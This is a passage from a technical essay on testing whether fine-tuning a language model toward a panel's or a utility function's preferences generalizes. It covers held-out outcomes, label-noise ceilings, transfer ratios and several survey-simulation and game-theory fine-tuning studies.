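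A test on 510 questions has a nominal standard error of 1.3 percentage points when agreement is 90%. The real uncertainty is larger because the questions cover only 75 outcomes, each appearing in about 14 questions. If the model misjudges one outcome, it may get all 14 wrong. A tester can account for this by resampling whole outcomes instead of single questions when computing the margin of error. It is also practical to collect simulated votes for all 2,775 new pairs, but adding questions about the same 75 outcomes doesn't make up for having so few outcomes.

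Holding out an outcome achieves little if training includes a near copy. Mazeika and colleagues' example outcomes include "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000". In other experiments, they found that the utility of an amount N of some good often lies close to the curve a ln(N) + b, which two points determine. If money follows such a curve and the panel's scores for $10 and $500,000 are 0 and 1, then $5,000 scores about 0.57. A model could reach that answer without understanding what the panel cares about. All amounts of money should therefore go on the same side of the split, and so should paraphrases and variants of one policy.

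A held-out outcome is "new" only in the sense that the model has received no information about the panel's choices on it. Llama's pretraining data already included text about carbon taxes and the death penalty, but the test doesn't require the topics themselves to be new.

Overlap can also arise when experimenters tune settings on outcomes that later appear in the test. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gives an example of how to report this. The experiment steers a model's choices by adding a vector to its internal activations. The experimenters used 50 pairs of tasks to select the layer where the vector is added and a separate sample of 150 pairs to measure the effect. They report that the samples shared two exact pairs (about 1% of the 150) and that 38 of the 150 pairs (25%) contained a task from the first sample. A fine-tuning study needs to report both figures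 too.

### The policy plot

Mazeika and colleagues write in their introduction that the change their method produces "generalizes robustly to scenarios beyond the training distribution". Agreement on held-out pairs can't support this, because the 2,550 test questions came from the same pool as the training questions. The remaining evidence is a plot of political preferences and a small test with open-ended questions.

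To make the plot, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 US policy proposals in areas such as healthcare, education and immigration, and used forced choices to measure each model's utilities for them. They did the same for more than 30 politicians and party averages, simulated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This gave each model and politician a list of 150 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists differ most, reduced each list to a point on a plane. The horizontal direction accounts for 74.0% of the variation and separates left from right, and the vertical direction accounts for 8.8%. Most untrained models are close together in the plot, but the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the assembly's votes lies elsewhere. The researchers conclude that its political bias is "visibly reduced".

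How much this adds depends on whether the 150 proposals were among the 373 training outcomes, which Mazeika and colleagues don't report. If all of them were, the plot shows the effect of training on trained outcomes in a different form. If none were, the plot would be the strongest evidence in the experiment, because every comparison behind it would involve two new outcomes. Comparing the two lists would show how many of the proposals were training outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues state that they have released their code and data.

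The plot would still be a weak measure of agreement with the panel. It has no labeled point for the citizen assembly, so a reader can see that the model moved but not how close it came to its target. A model that had become indifferent between most policies might also land between the left and right politicians. The same Llama model simulated both the citizens and the politicians, so the reference points on the plot come from the same simulator as the target. A more direct test would compare the correlation between the model's and the panel's utilities for the 150 proposals before and after training.

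On this evidence, generalization beyond the trained outcomes is possible but unproven. Parts of the paper's conference version are worded more cautiously than its introduction. They describe the fine-tuning method as a proof of concept, and likewise the experiments that use language models in place of human participants.

### Baselines and ceilings

Agreement scores of 90.6% and 73.2% cannot be judged on a scale from 0 to 100%, because guessing would already give about 50%. Most choosers also agree on many comparisons, because the outcomes include both an asteroid that devastates the Earth and the gift of a horse. The untrained model's 73.2% includes these easy comparisons.

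One way to take the starting point into account is to look at the disagreement that training removed. It fell from 26.8% of the questions to 9.4%, and

$$\frac{26.8 - 9.4}{26.8} \approx 0.65$$

so about 65% of the original disagreement disappeared. This is a net figure. The same result would follow if training corrected 17.4% of the questions and spoiled none, or corrected 22.4% and spoiled 5%. Separate scores for the questions that the original model got right and wrong would show which of these happened, and they would also keep the easy questions from hiding the effect on contested ones.

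Some of the gain may not reflect a change in preferences. For example, if the untrained model answers "A" in both orders on a fifth of the questions, and the test presents each question in only one order, about half of those answers will be wrong, which lowers its accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Soft-target training removes the preference for a letter, as long as both orders occur in the data, and would recover many of those points even if the target contained no new opinions. Mazeika and colleagues find that order effects become rare only in larger models, so an 8B model may well have had them. Averaging the original model's answers over both orders gives a fairer baseline. A stricter control is a second model trained on the same questions with its own averaged preferences as the target. Both models are then trained on the same format, so the difference between them is due to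 the panel.

At the other end of the scale, errors in the labels put a ceiling on the score. If 70% of all simulated citizens would choose an outcome, the chance that at least four of six do so is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{6}\binom{6}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{6-k} \approx 0.74$$

In another 19% of panels the vote is tied at three to three, and in 7% the majority favours the wrong outcome. Even a model that predicted the citizens' views perfectly would therefore disagree with some of the labels. Its score depends on how the experimenter handles ties, which the paper does not specify.

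| True share for the favoured outcome | Majority right | Tied | Majority wrong | Best score, ties broken by a coin | Best score, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 28% | 18% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% | 84% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 2% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 98% | 1% | under 1% | 99% | over 99% |

The best possible score on the whole test depends on how many questions were close. The paper doesn't report the distribution of votes, so the fine-tuned model's 90.6% could reflect either nearly complete or noticeably incomplete transfer of the panel's majority preferences. If every question had a true split of 76 to 24 and ties were broken at random, the best possible score would be 90.7%, and the model would have learned almost everything there was to learn. If most questions were nearly unanimous, the best possible score would be close to 100%, and the remaining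 9.4% would be real errors.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by using a bigger panel for the test questions than for training. With 60 voters and a true share of 70%, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. An odd number of voters rules out ties. Label errors do help to detect pair memorization. No rule or score predicts which side of a close question six citizens happened to take, so a model whose agreement on trained questions exceeds the ceiling must have memorized some of the votes.

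### The transfer ratio

Agreement scores from different tests are hard to compare when the tests start from different levels. The transfer ratio measures how much of the trained change reaches an untrained test:

$$R = \frac{\text{shift toward the target on the untrained test}}{\text{shift toward the target on trained comparisons}}$$

Both shifts must use the same scale. Suppose the model's average probability for the outcome the panel favours rises from 55% to 75% on trained pairs, and from 70% to 76% on pairs of two new outcomes. The shifts are 20 and 6 percentage points, so R is 6/20, or 0.3. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and a negative ratio means the model moved away from the panel on the new pairs.

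The model in this example had less room to improve on the new pairs. If the panel's own average is 80% on both sets, training closed 20 of the 25 points between the model and the panel on the trained pairs, and 6 of the 10 points on the new pairs. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, which makes the transfer look much better than 0.3 does. Both ratios are correct, but 0.3 compares the gains in points, while 0.75 compares the share of each gap that training closed. Testers can make the two ratios equal by choosing trained and untrained questions on which the original model was equally far from the panel.

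The unit also matters, because a percentage point near 50% represents a smaller change in preference than one near 100%. In the toy case with per-outcome scores, the two trained pairs each moved by 16 points, while the held-out pair of the rate rise and the carbon tax moved by 52, a ratio of more than 3. In utilities the ratio is 2, since each trained difference changed by 1 and the held-out difference by 2. The ratio exceeds 1 on both scales because one outcome's score rose and the other's fell, and only the held-out pair includes both outcomes. A ratio above 1 on held-out pairs is therefore not evidence of a general rule, and the same model would have a ratio of 0 on pairs of two new outcomes.

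The published scores for the citizen-assembly experiment are not enough to compute a transfer ratio. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement on the test questions before and after training, but not on the trained questions, so the ratio's denominator is missing.

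## Testing unseen outcomes and new domains

A held-out outcome can differ from the trained ones by a few words or cover a different subject, so a single score for all new outcomes can hide large differences in how well the training generalizes. A model might match the panel's choices on a reworded carbon tax but, on the death penalty, still choose as it did before training. Grouping the test outcomes by their distance from the training set shows where the effect of training fades.

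### A test graded by distance

Suppose the training outcomes, such as "The US introduces a carbon tax", cover energy, taxes and the federal budget but not crime.

| Distance | Example | What the panel's answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded outcome | "Washington puts a price on greenhouse emissions" | Recognizing the same policy in other words |
| New outcome of a trained kind | A higher federal tax on gasoline | Carrying a value over from similar policies |
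| New kind of outcome | Abolition of the federal death penalty | A broader way of valuing policies, or knowledge of what people with the panel's other opinions tend to think |
| New domain | A longer life for one stranger or $50,000 for another | A way of valuing that doesn't depend on policy |

To test a new kind of outcome, the experimenter removes every outcome of that kind from training, along with mixed cases such as a tax that pays for prisons. One kind may be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to hold out several, or to train several models, leaving out a different kind each time. The panel has to vote on the test questions at every distance from the training data, including those on lives and money.

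Testers can then compute a transfer ratio for each distance. The ratio should fall quickly as distance grows if the model has learned only a score for each outcome, and more slowly if it has learned a general rule for valuing outcomes. If training has shifted the model's character, the ratio may hardly fall at all, except on questions where the panel disagrees with the character.

### Measuring distance and prior knowledge

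The categories in such a table are a matter of judgement, so a numerical measure is a useful check. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A test outcome's position on the distance scale is determined by its similarity to the closest trained outcome.

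Embedding similarity also helps to find near-duplicates. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used it to compare their training questions with those of a test set. They read pairs with a similarity between 0.8 and 1 and found that a threshold of 0.87 caught every pair of equivalent questions. This threshold is deliberately cautious, so it also flags some pairs that differ. Another embedding model or type of text would need its own threshold. After flagging items, the tester has to drop them or report the score without them.

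Comparing words is easier but cruder. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used ROUGE-L to keep their questions varied, discarding any new question that scored above 0.6 against an existing one. In its usual form, ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the number of words in both texts. "The US introduces a carbon tax" and "The US repeals a carbon tax" share five words, so they score 10/12, or 0.83. The first sentence scores only 2/13, about 0.15, against the paraphrase "Washington puts a price on greenhouse emissions", because they share only the word "a". A filter at 0.6 would therefore discard the sentence about the opposite policy but keep the paraphrase.

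Detecting the opposite policy is still useful, because a panel's opinion of introducing a tax largely determines its opinion of repealing it. Neither measure shows how well the panel's utilities for trained outcomes predict its utility for a new one. A nearest-neighbour estimate does, by averaging the panel's utilities for the trained outcomes most similar to the new one. If the fine-tuned model agrees with the panel no more often than this estimate does, topic overlap is enough to explain the model's score.

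A language model's training text also includes a great deal about how Republicans, Nigerians or economists tend to answer. To measure how well this knowledge predicts the panel's choices, the tester can give the original model a description of the panel's members, and perhaps a sample of the panel's votes, and ask it to answer as the panel would. If the fine-tuned model does no better on new outcomes, it may have learned only which group to imitate.

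It is hard to find experiments that train a model toward target utilities and report a separate score for held-out outcomes, even in work from 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that held out survey questions, countries, political topics or games.

### New survey questions and new populations

Early work of this kind focused on one subject. *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024) fine-tuned models on people's 0-to-100 ratings of battery electric cars, given before and after an intervention such as news that some manufacturers may offer free charging.

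In a much broader study, Suh and colleagues trained four models on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey series. Each prompt named one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, and the models were trained to predict the share of that group that gave each answer. One test set, OpinionQA, has about 500 questions from 14 other surveys in the same series. The other has 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution designs and runs.

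They measured error as the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, weighted by how far they move along the answer scale. Predicting "somewhat likely" when the real answer is "very likely" therefore adds less error than predicting "very unlikely". Spreading the probability evenly over all options gives an error of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Resampling the human respondents gives 0.031 and 0.033, which is about the lowest error a model could be expected to reach. In the table below, "gap closed" is the part of the difference between the best prompted result and this resampling error that training removed.

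| Model | OpinionQA: best prompt | After training | Gap closed | General Social Survey: best prompt | After training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 47% | 0.206 | 0.121 | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 49% | 0.194 | 0.113 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 47% | 0.175 | 0.115 | 42% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 41% | 0.160 | 0.096 | 50% |

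The gains were about as large on the other institution's survey as on Pew's. Topic overlap probably accounts for some of the gains. OpinionQA takes 68 questions from a survey on gender and leadership, and the training data include a later Pew survey on the same topic. But OpinionQA also takes 44 questions from a survey on guns, and no training survey was about guns. Suh and colleagues report that the improvement held for each survey.

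The soft targets also mattered for new questions. When Llama-2-7B trained only on each group's most common answer, its error on OpinionQA was 0.163, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.173. Starting from the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had already been through RLHF, gave nearly the same error on OpinionQA (0.109) as starting from the base model, but a clearly higher one on the General Social Survey (0.148 instead of 0.121). Preference fine-tuning usually starts from chat models, so it may have the same problem. Training on a random quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the total improvement.

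A model could lower its average error by learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To check whether this had happened, Suh and colleagues compared the model's predictions for one group with the real answers of another. Among people, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although its training had included only two of them. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Training also closed an average of 44.7% of the gap for age groups, although it had included none of them.

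This is good evidence that the model generalizes to new questions, but not that its own choices follow a general valuation rule. The prompt names the group, and the model had already seen plenty of text in pretraining about what Southerners or people over 65 think. Training may have taught it to turn that knowledge into well-spread percentages. The result is somewhat encouraging for preference fine-tuning because it suggests that a model can work out a group's opinions on questions it has not seen. It does not show whether the model would adopt those opinions when the prompt names no group.

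In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a control that shows how much of such a gain can come from something other than knowledge of the group. They trained models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 of 65 countries. They held out eight African countries, eleven medium-GDP countries (some of them also in the African group), and questions 199 to 259. In the control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a similarity score, where the maximum of 1 means that the predicted and real distributions are identical.

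| Test | Untrained | Trained, random country in prompt | Trained, correct country in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Trained questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| New questions, trained countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

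New questions were harder for the model than new countries. On new questions, it also kept 84% to 90% of its gain when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of what it had learned there was how people anywhere tend to spread their answers. This test somewhat overstates the effect, because countries resemble one another and a randomly chosen wrong country may have nearly the same answers as the right one. Cao and colleagues stress that naming the wrong country hurt the trained models more than the untrained ones. For this model, the average loss from naming the wrong country was 0.037 after training and 0.014 before, so training did add some sensitivity to the country. The predictions still varied less from country to country than the human answers did.

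The size of the gain depended largely on the model's starting point. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B-Base's average similarity to the real distributions from 0.765 to 0.812, and the Instruct version's from 0.613 to 0.823. On a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, the Instruct version's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten trained countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the eleven medium-GDP countries.

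Cao and colleagues also shuffled the answer options. The Instruct version's performance worsened by 0.061 and 0.075 on the trained questions, but by only 0.022 to 0.024 on the new ones. The model may have partly memorized which letters were popular for each trained question, which would explain the larger drop. Researchers testing preference fine-tuning can run the same check by swapping A and B in both trained and new pairs.

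As with the swapped-country control, a tester can compare a model trained on a citizen panel's votes with a different panel, such as one of only Republicans, on new outcomes. If training brings the model equally close to both panels, it has learned either something that most people share or simply to answer without a bias toward one letter. Models of human choice in general need a similar check. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a language model on a large body of behavioural data to predict what people do in many tasks. Such a model can score well by picking up regularities in the answers. A tester can check for this by deleting the information a choice should depend on, such as the payoffs, and seeing whether accuracy stays high.

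### From one political topic to another

The survey studies trained models to predict other people's opinions, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the opinions a model gives when the prompt names no group. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science), with a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply to each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on either the left-leaning or the right-leaning replies about a single topic. GPT-4 graded the fine-tuned models' answers on every topic as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and each model's score was its average grade.

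The researchers used GPT-3.5 to find and remove every training question that touched on another topic. Even so, training on one topic generally shifted the model's replies on the others in the same direction. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning replies about race. Some rightward shifts came close to 2, the full width of the scale. A hundred examples could produce a robust shift, and so could a larger training set in which only 2% of the examples were partisan.

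The filter makes topic overlap an unlikely explanation, since questions about race have little to do with science policy. The result doesn't require a general valuation rule either. Americans' opinions on different political issues tend to go together, and a model trained on millions of political arguments can predict which opinion on science usually accompanies a given opinion on race. Training on some of these opinions may only establish that the speaker is a conservative, a character shift that would explain why so few examples were enough. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a similarly tight link for personas, where changes inside the trained domain closely predicted changes outside it (R² = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

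GPT-4 both wrote the training replies and judged the results, so it might have recognized partisan phrases that the model now used on every topic. Three human annotators and two other language models largely agreed with its grades. To check that the effect went beyond style, Chen and colleagues also gave the models the Political Compass Test, a standard questionnaire that can separate political opinions from phrasing. It can't show whether a model learned a general rule or adopted a partisan character, because either would move its answers to the right.

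A panel with an unusual mix of opinions could show whether a model rates policies by their content or answers like a typical partisan. Suppose the panel's members want stricter immigration rules and stricter gun laws. A model that trains only on their immigration votes and learns to answer like a typical conservative will get the gun questions wrong. If training also includes their votes on several topics other than guns, a model that rates policies by their content has a chance of getting the gun questions right. The citizen assembly of Mazeika and colleagues would be a fairly good target for this test, since no single partisan character fits a panel of Democrats and Republicans.

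### From one game to another

There is no formula for a panel's opinions, so nobody can calculate what it would say about an entirely new kind of question. A utility function from economics does give an answer for every new game. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o toward two such functions, a self-interested one and a moral one. Both have the form

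$$u(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here π(x, ŷ) is the number of points a player expects from strategy x if the opponent plays as the player believes they will, and π(x, x) is the number expected if the opponent also plays x. The second term represents Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. Its weight, κ, is 0 for the self-interested function and 0.5 for the moral one.

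All the training examples, 400 for each function, came from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees this before choosing. In one example, both get 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. A self-interested second player always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The first player assumes that 28% of people cooperate after the first player cooperates and 11% cooperate after the first player defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points and defecting 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so a self-interested first player cooperates. The model trained on written calculations like these and their answers.

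The tests included two other games. In the trust game, the first player can invest money that grows, and the second player returns part of it or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or an unequal split, and both get only 10 points if the second player rejects it. The table shows how often the model chose each action before and after training toward self-interest.

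| Second player's action | Purely self-interested player | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Trust game: return money | 0% | 95% | 55% |
| Ultimatum game: accept the offer | 100% | 92% | 56% |

The transfer ratio for the trust game is (95 − 55)/98, or about 0.41. That is surprisingly low, because the second player faces the same decision as after cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, between a larger payoff alone and a smaller shared one. The errors also went against self-interest, as the model returned money in 33% of cases when keeping it was worth 80 points and in 77% when keeping it was worth 90. In the ultimatum game, the ratio is about −0.37. The trained model never accepted an offer of 15 points, although rejecting it left only 10, whereas the untrained model had accepted it 54% of the time.

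Each of these decisions requires only comparing two numbers, so a model that had learned to maximize its own points would have made them correctly. The answer format may explain part of the failure. Training taught the model to calculate before answering, but the test instructions for the untrained model allowed at most 20 characters. If the trained model had the same limit, it had no room to calculate. But even in the game it was trained on, it cooperated every time as first player, although its stated beliefs about the opponent implied that this would lose points. Lu and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the training set, which contained many cases where cooperating first was the best move.

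Training toward the moral function gave a similar result. According to the paper, a Kantian player in the ultimatum game proposes an unequal split and accepts any offer. The trained model always proposed an equal split and accepted only 49% of offers. The estimate of κ fitted to its choices in all three games rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5. Because this fit includes the trained game, a close match to the target can hide failures in the other two.

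Still, training changed the model's behavior more than prompting did. When Lu and colleagues used a prompt to describe the untrained model as self-interested or moral, it kept cooperating at high rates and hardly responded to the payoffs.

They then tested the models in new domains. In a pricing game, two firms set prices over 300 rounds. In a single round, two competing self-interested firms would charge 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. The moral function gives half its weight to the profit a firm would make if its rival charged the same price. That profit is highest at 1.93, so two firms following the function in a single round would charge about 1.71. In the experiment, the moral models instead charged less than the self-interested ones, whether the prompt encouraged high prices or competition. When it encouraged competition, they often charged less than 1.47.

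There were only three runs for each pair of models, and repeated play can support many different prices. But the result fits a character shift better than the function the model was trained on, because people commonly consider low prices fair. A broad character shift might also explain why fine-tuning improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), which neither function predicts.

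The other new domain, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars, shows why a test needs a known target, since a utility function over points doesn't determine what a passenger's life is worth. The untrained model and both trained models always answered that a car should swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians. They differed in how willing they were to buy a car that saves the most lives. The self-interested model rated its willingness at 20 out of 100 when a family member would be riding along and at 88 when it would be a coworker. Lu and colleagues interpreted the difference as self-interest. But the model itself would be a passenger in both cases, and its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers was 0 in the family case. The moral model gave 66 and 67, compared with 66 and 71 for the untrained model. Training clearly changed the self-interested model's answers,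 but we can't tell whether it brought them closer to the target.

Correct choices on new problems don't prove that a model has the right rule either. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave models a customer's past investment choices in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, and asked for recommendations at new prices. The customer divides a budget between two assets. Only one will pay out, and each is equally likely to do so. A simulated customer's choices depend on risk aversion, ρ, and disappointment aversion, β, which gives extra weight to the worse result. For a customer with ρ = 0.45 and β = 0.1, GPT-5's recommendations were on average within 5% of the best allocation after only five past choices. But even after 125 choices, the value of β that best fitted its recommendations stayed near 0.

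The reason is that β makes little difference for this customer. If one asset costs twice as much as the other, the formula puts 79% of the customer's holdings in the cheaper asset, compared with 82% if β were 0. A recommender that ignored disappointment would therefore be almost right. With β = 0.9, the figure drops to 53%, and the same mistake would be obvious. The past choices did contain the necessary information, since Anthropic's Claude and simple statistical methods such as nearest-neighbour prediction recovered both parameters over most of the range. A test of preference fine-tuning has the same weakness if the panel, the original model and a stock partisan would mostly agree on its new outcomes.

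## Checking whether the whole utility function moved

Agreement scores count right and wrong choices, so they don't show which outcomes changed value or by how much. Refitting the Thurstonian model after training gives every outcome a new value, which the tester can compare with its old value and the panel's. Even if the values have moved as intended, the tester still has to check that the edited choices are consistent with one another.

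### Refitting after the edit

The tester puts trained and untrained outcomes into one pool and asks the original and the tuned model about the same pairs. Some pairs must compare a trained outcome with an untrained one, because otherwise the fit would produce two separate scales with no known distance between them. The adaptive procedure of Mazeika and colleagues is a poor choice because it tends to select pairs whose outcomes have close fitted means, so it would select different pairs for each model. The tester must also fit a separate utility function to the panel's votes on all the outcomes.

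Each outcome has an old utility, a new one and a target. We can compare the three lists by correlation even if their zeros and units differ. A high correlation between the new utilities and the target isn't enough to show that the utilities moved, because the old ones usually correlate with the target too. When Mazeika and colleagues simulated US politicians, the utilities of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and even those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Almost any two choosers would agree far more than that on a more varied list with many easy comparisons.

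To separate what training added from what was already there, the tester can regress the new utilities on both the old ones and the target. If all three lists are standardized, the weight on the target is

$$w_t = \frac{r_{nt} - r_{ot}\,r_{no}}{1 - r_{ot}^2}$$

where r_nt is the correlation between the new utilities and the target, r_no the correlation between the new and the old utilities, and r_ot the correlation between the old utilities and the target. Exchanging r_nt and r_no gives the weight on the old utilities. The following numbers are invented.

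| Outcomes | Old and target | New and target | New and old | Weight on target | Weight on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The untrained outcomes correlate with the target at 0.65, up from 0.60 before training, and nearly all the weight is still on the old utilities. Pooling trained and untrained outcomes would hide this. With 80 trained and 20 untrained outcomes, and the same mean and spread in both groups, the pooled correlation with the target is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.89.

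The tester can then look for individual outcomes whose utilities training barely moved. This requires putting the three fits on the same zero and unit, using at least two reference outcomes that the model and the panel valued alike before training. The fraction of the intended move that training achieved for an outcome is then its new utility minus its old one, divided by the target minus the old one. A fraction near 0 means the utility barely changed. The fraction means little when the target is close to the old utility, so the tester should leave those outcomes out. Training may also have moved the reference outcomes, so it is worth repeating the calculation with different ones. The outcomes that barely moved may have something in common, such as a subject like crime or an opening like "You receive".

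Two fits of the same model differ a little, so fitting the original model twice shows how much an outcome's value can change without any training. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted means hardly depended on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, but depended more on the number of answers per prompt. They do not report correlations between old, new and target utilities for the model they trained on the citizen assembly's votes.

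### Properties that nobody trained

A cycle occurs when a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. No set of fixed utilities can produce a cycle, so refitted utilities can't show one, and testers have to look for cycles in the raw choices. Coin flips would create a cycle in a quarter of all triples (sets of three outcomes). Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models, before any editing.

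Pair memorization should raise this rate, but only in certain triples. Suppose a model ranks a carbon tax first, a higher minimum wage second and a rate rise third, and training reverses only its choice between the tax and the rate rise. The model now picks the rate rise over the tax, the tax over the wage and the wage over the rate rise, which is a cycle. Reversing only the tax and the wage, which are neighbours in the ranking, would have produced a new but consistent order. Most random triples contain no reversed pair, so a more sensitive test takes each pair that training reversed and adds an untrained outcome that used to rank between the two.

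Lotteries test whether the new value belongs to the outcome or only to the sentence used in training. A chooser who maximizes expected utility values a lottery L, which gives outcome o_i with probability p_i, at

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(o_i)$$

Mazeika and colleagues measured the average difference between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its outcomes in unedited models. Some lotteries stated the odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others left the model to infer them, for example when it valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and the victories of individual candidates. For both kinds of lottery, the difference was smaller in more capable models.

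After an edit, the tester can check whether the utilities of lotteries changed along with those of the outcomes in them. Suppose training lowers the utility of a carbon tax from 1 to −1, while "no change" stays at 0. An even chance of the two had a utility of 0.5 and should now have a utility of −0.5. If the refitted utility is 0.4, it has fallen by only a tenth of the expected amount. The tester also needs to know how far the model's lottery utilities were from their expected values before training, because the Thurstonian scale is based on how consistently a model chooses, and equal steps on it may not be equal steps in expected utility.

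Exchange rates can reveal when training has matched the target on every trained pair but left other outcomes on the old scale. Suppose a model's utility for saving N lives in a country is ln(N) + b, where b differs by country. The exchange rate between two countries' lives is then e raised to the difference between their b values. Before training, b is 0 for the United States and 2.30 for both Japan and Brazil, so the model values one Japanese or Brazilian life as much as ten American lives. The target values all lives equally, but the training questions mention only Americans and Japanese. Training matches the target on all of these questions by moving the American and Japanese b values to 1.15.

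| Rate of exchange | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life (trained) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| American lives per Brazilian life | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Japanese lives per Brazilian life | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |

Every trained answer is now right, and the exchange rate between American and Brazilian lives has improved. But the model, which used to value Japanese and Brazilian lives equally, now treats 3.2 Japanese lives as worth one Brazilian life. With all variances at 1, the chance that it would save ten Japanese over five Brazilians falls from 69% to 37%. Whether the other rates end up correct depends on luck, because the training questions fix only the difference between the American and Japanese values. If training had raised the American value to 2.30 and left the Japanese value unchanged, all three rates would have been correct.

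Mazeika and colleagues compute such rates from the fitted curves and drop any good whose utilities lie too far from its curve. An edit that changes the utility of "100 lives" but not "1,000 lives" could worsen the fit enough to remove that good from the results. Anyone testing an edited model should therefore report how many goods they drop before and after training.

The last of these properties is what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third option that is worse than both of the others shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Preference fine-tuning on pairs never includes a third option, so this property is a fair test of whether the model applies its new values to a slightly different question.

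### Training a model toward a known attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster ran the most complete check of this kind on a fine-tuned model. Their portfolio questions state an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the target utility is

$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$$

The parameter β measures risk aversion. When β is 0, only the return counts. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained toward a β of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and another toward 0.0045.

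To recover β after training, they asked about menus absent from the training data, each in both orders to cancel any preference for a letter. They then fitted the corrected A-minus-B gap Δz to the differences between the portfolios:

$$\Delta z = \kappa\,\Delta\mu - \kappa\beta\,\Delta R$$

Here κ is how many logits the gap grows per unit of utility, so it measures how decisively the model chooses. β is minus the ratio of the two slopes. κ cancels in that ratio, so β is comparable before and after training even though the model became much more decisive.

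For each β, the last column of the table gives the expected return at which a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30% is as good as one with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%.

| Model | Target β | Recovered β (standard error) | κ | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.0091 (0.0004) | 0.04 | 16.0% |
| Nearly indifferent to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 (0.000003) | 1.00 | 10.04% (target 10.05%) |
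| Moderately risk-averse | 0.0045 | 0.004560 (0.000017) | 0.72 | 12.54% (target 12.50%) |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by Buchanan and Foster's standard errors, although the two authors write that both lie inside. The first estimate is about 4.3 standard errors (0.000013) below its target and the second is about 3.5 standard errors (0.00006) above, whereas a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. The misses hardly matter in practice, since they change the required return by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The same prompt always gives the same logits, so the standard errors reflect departures from the formula and not sampling noise.

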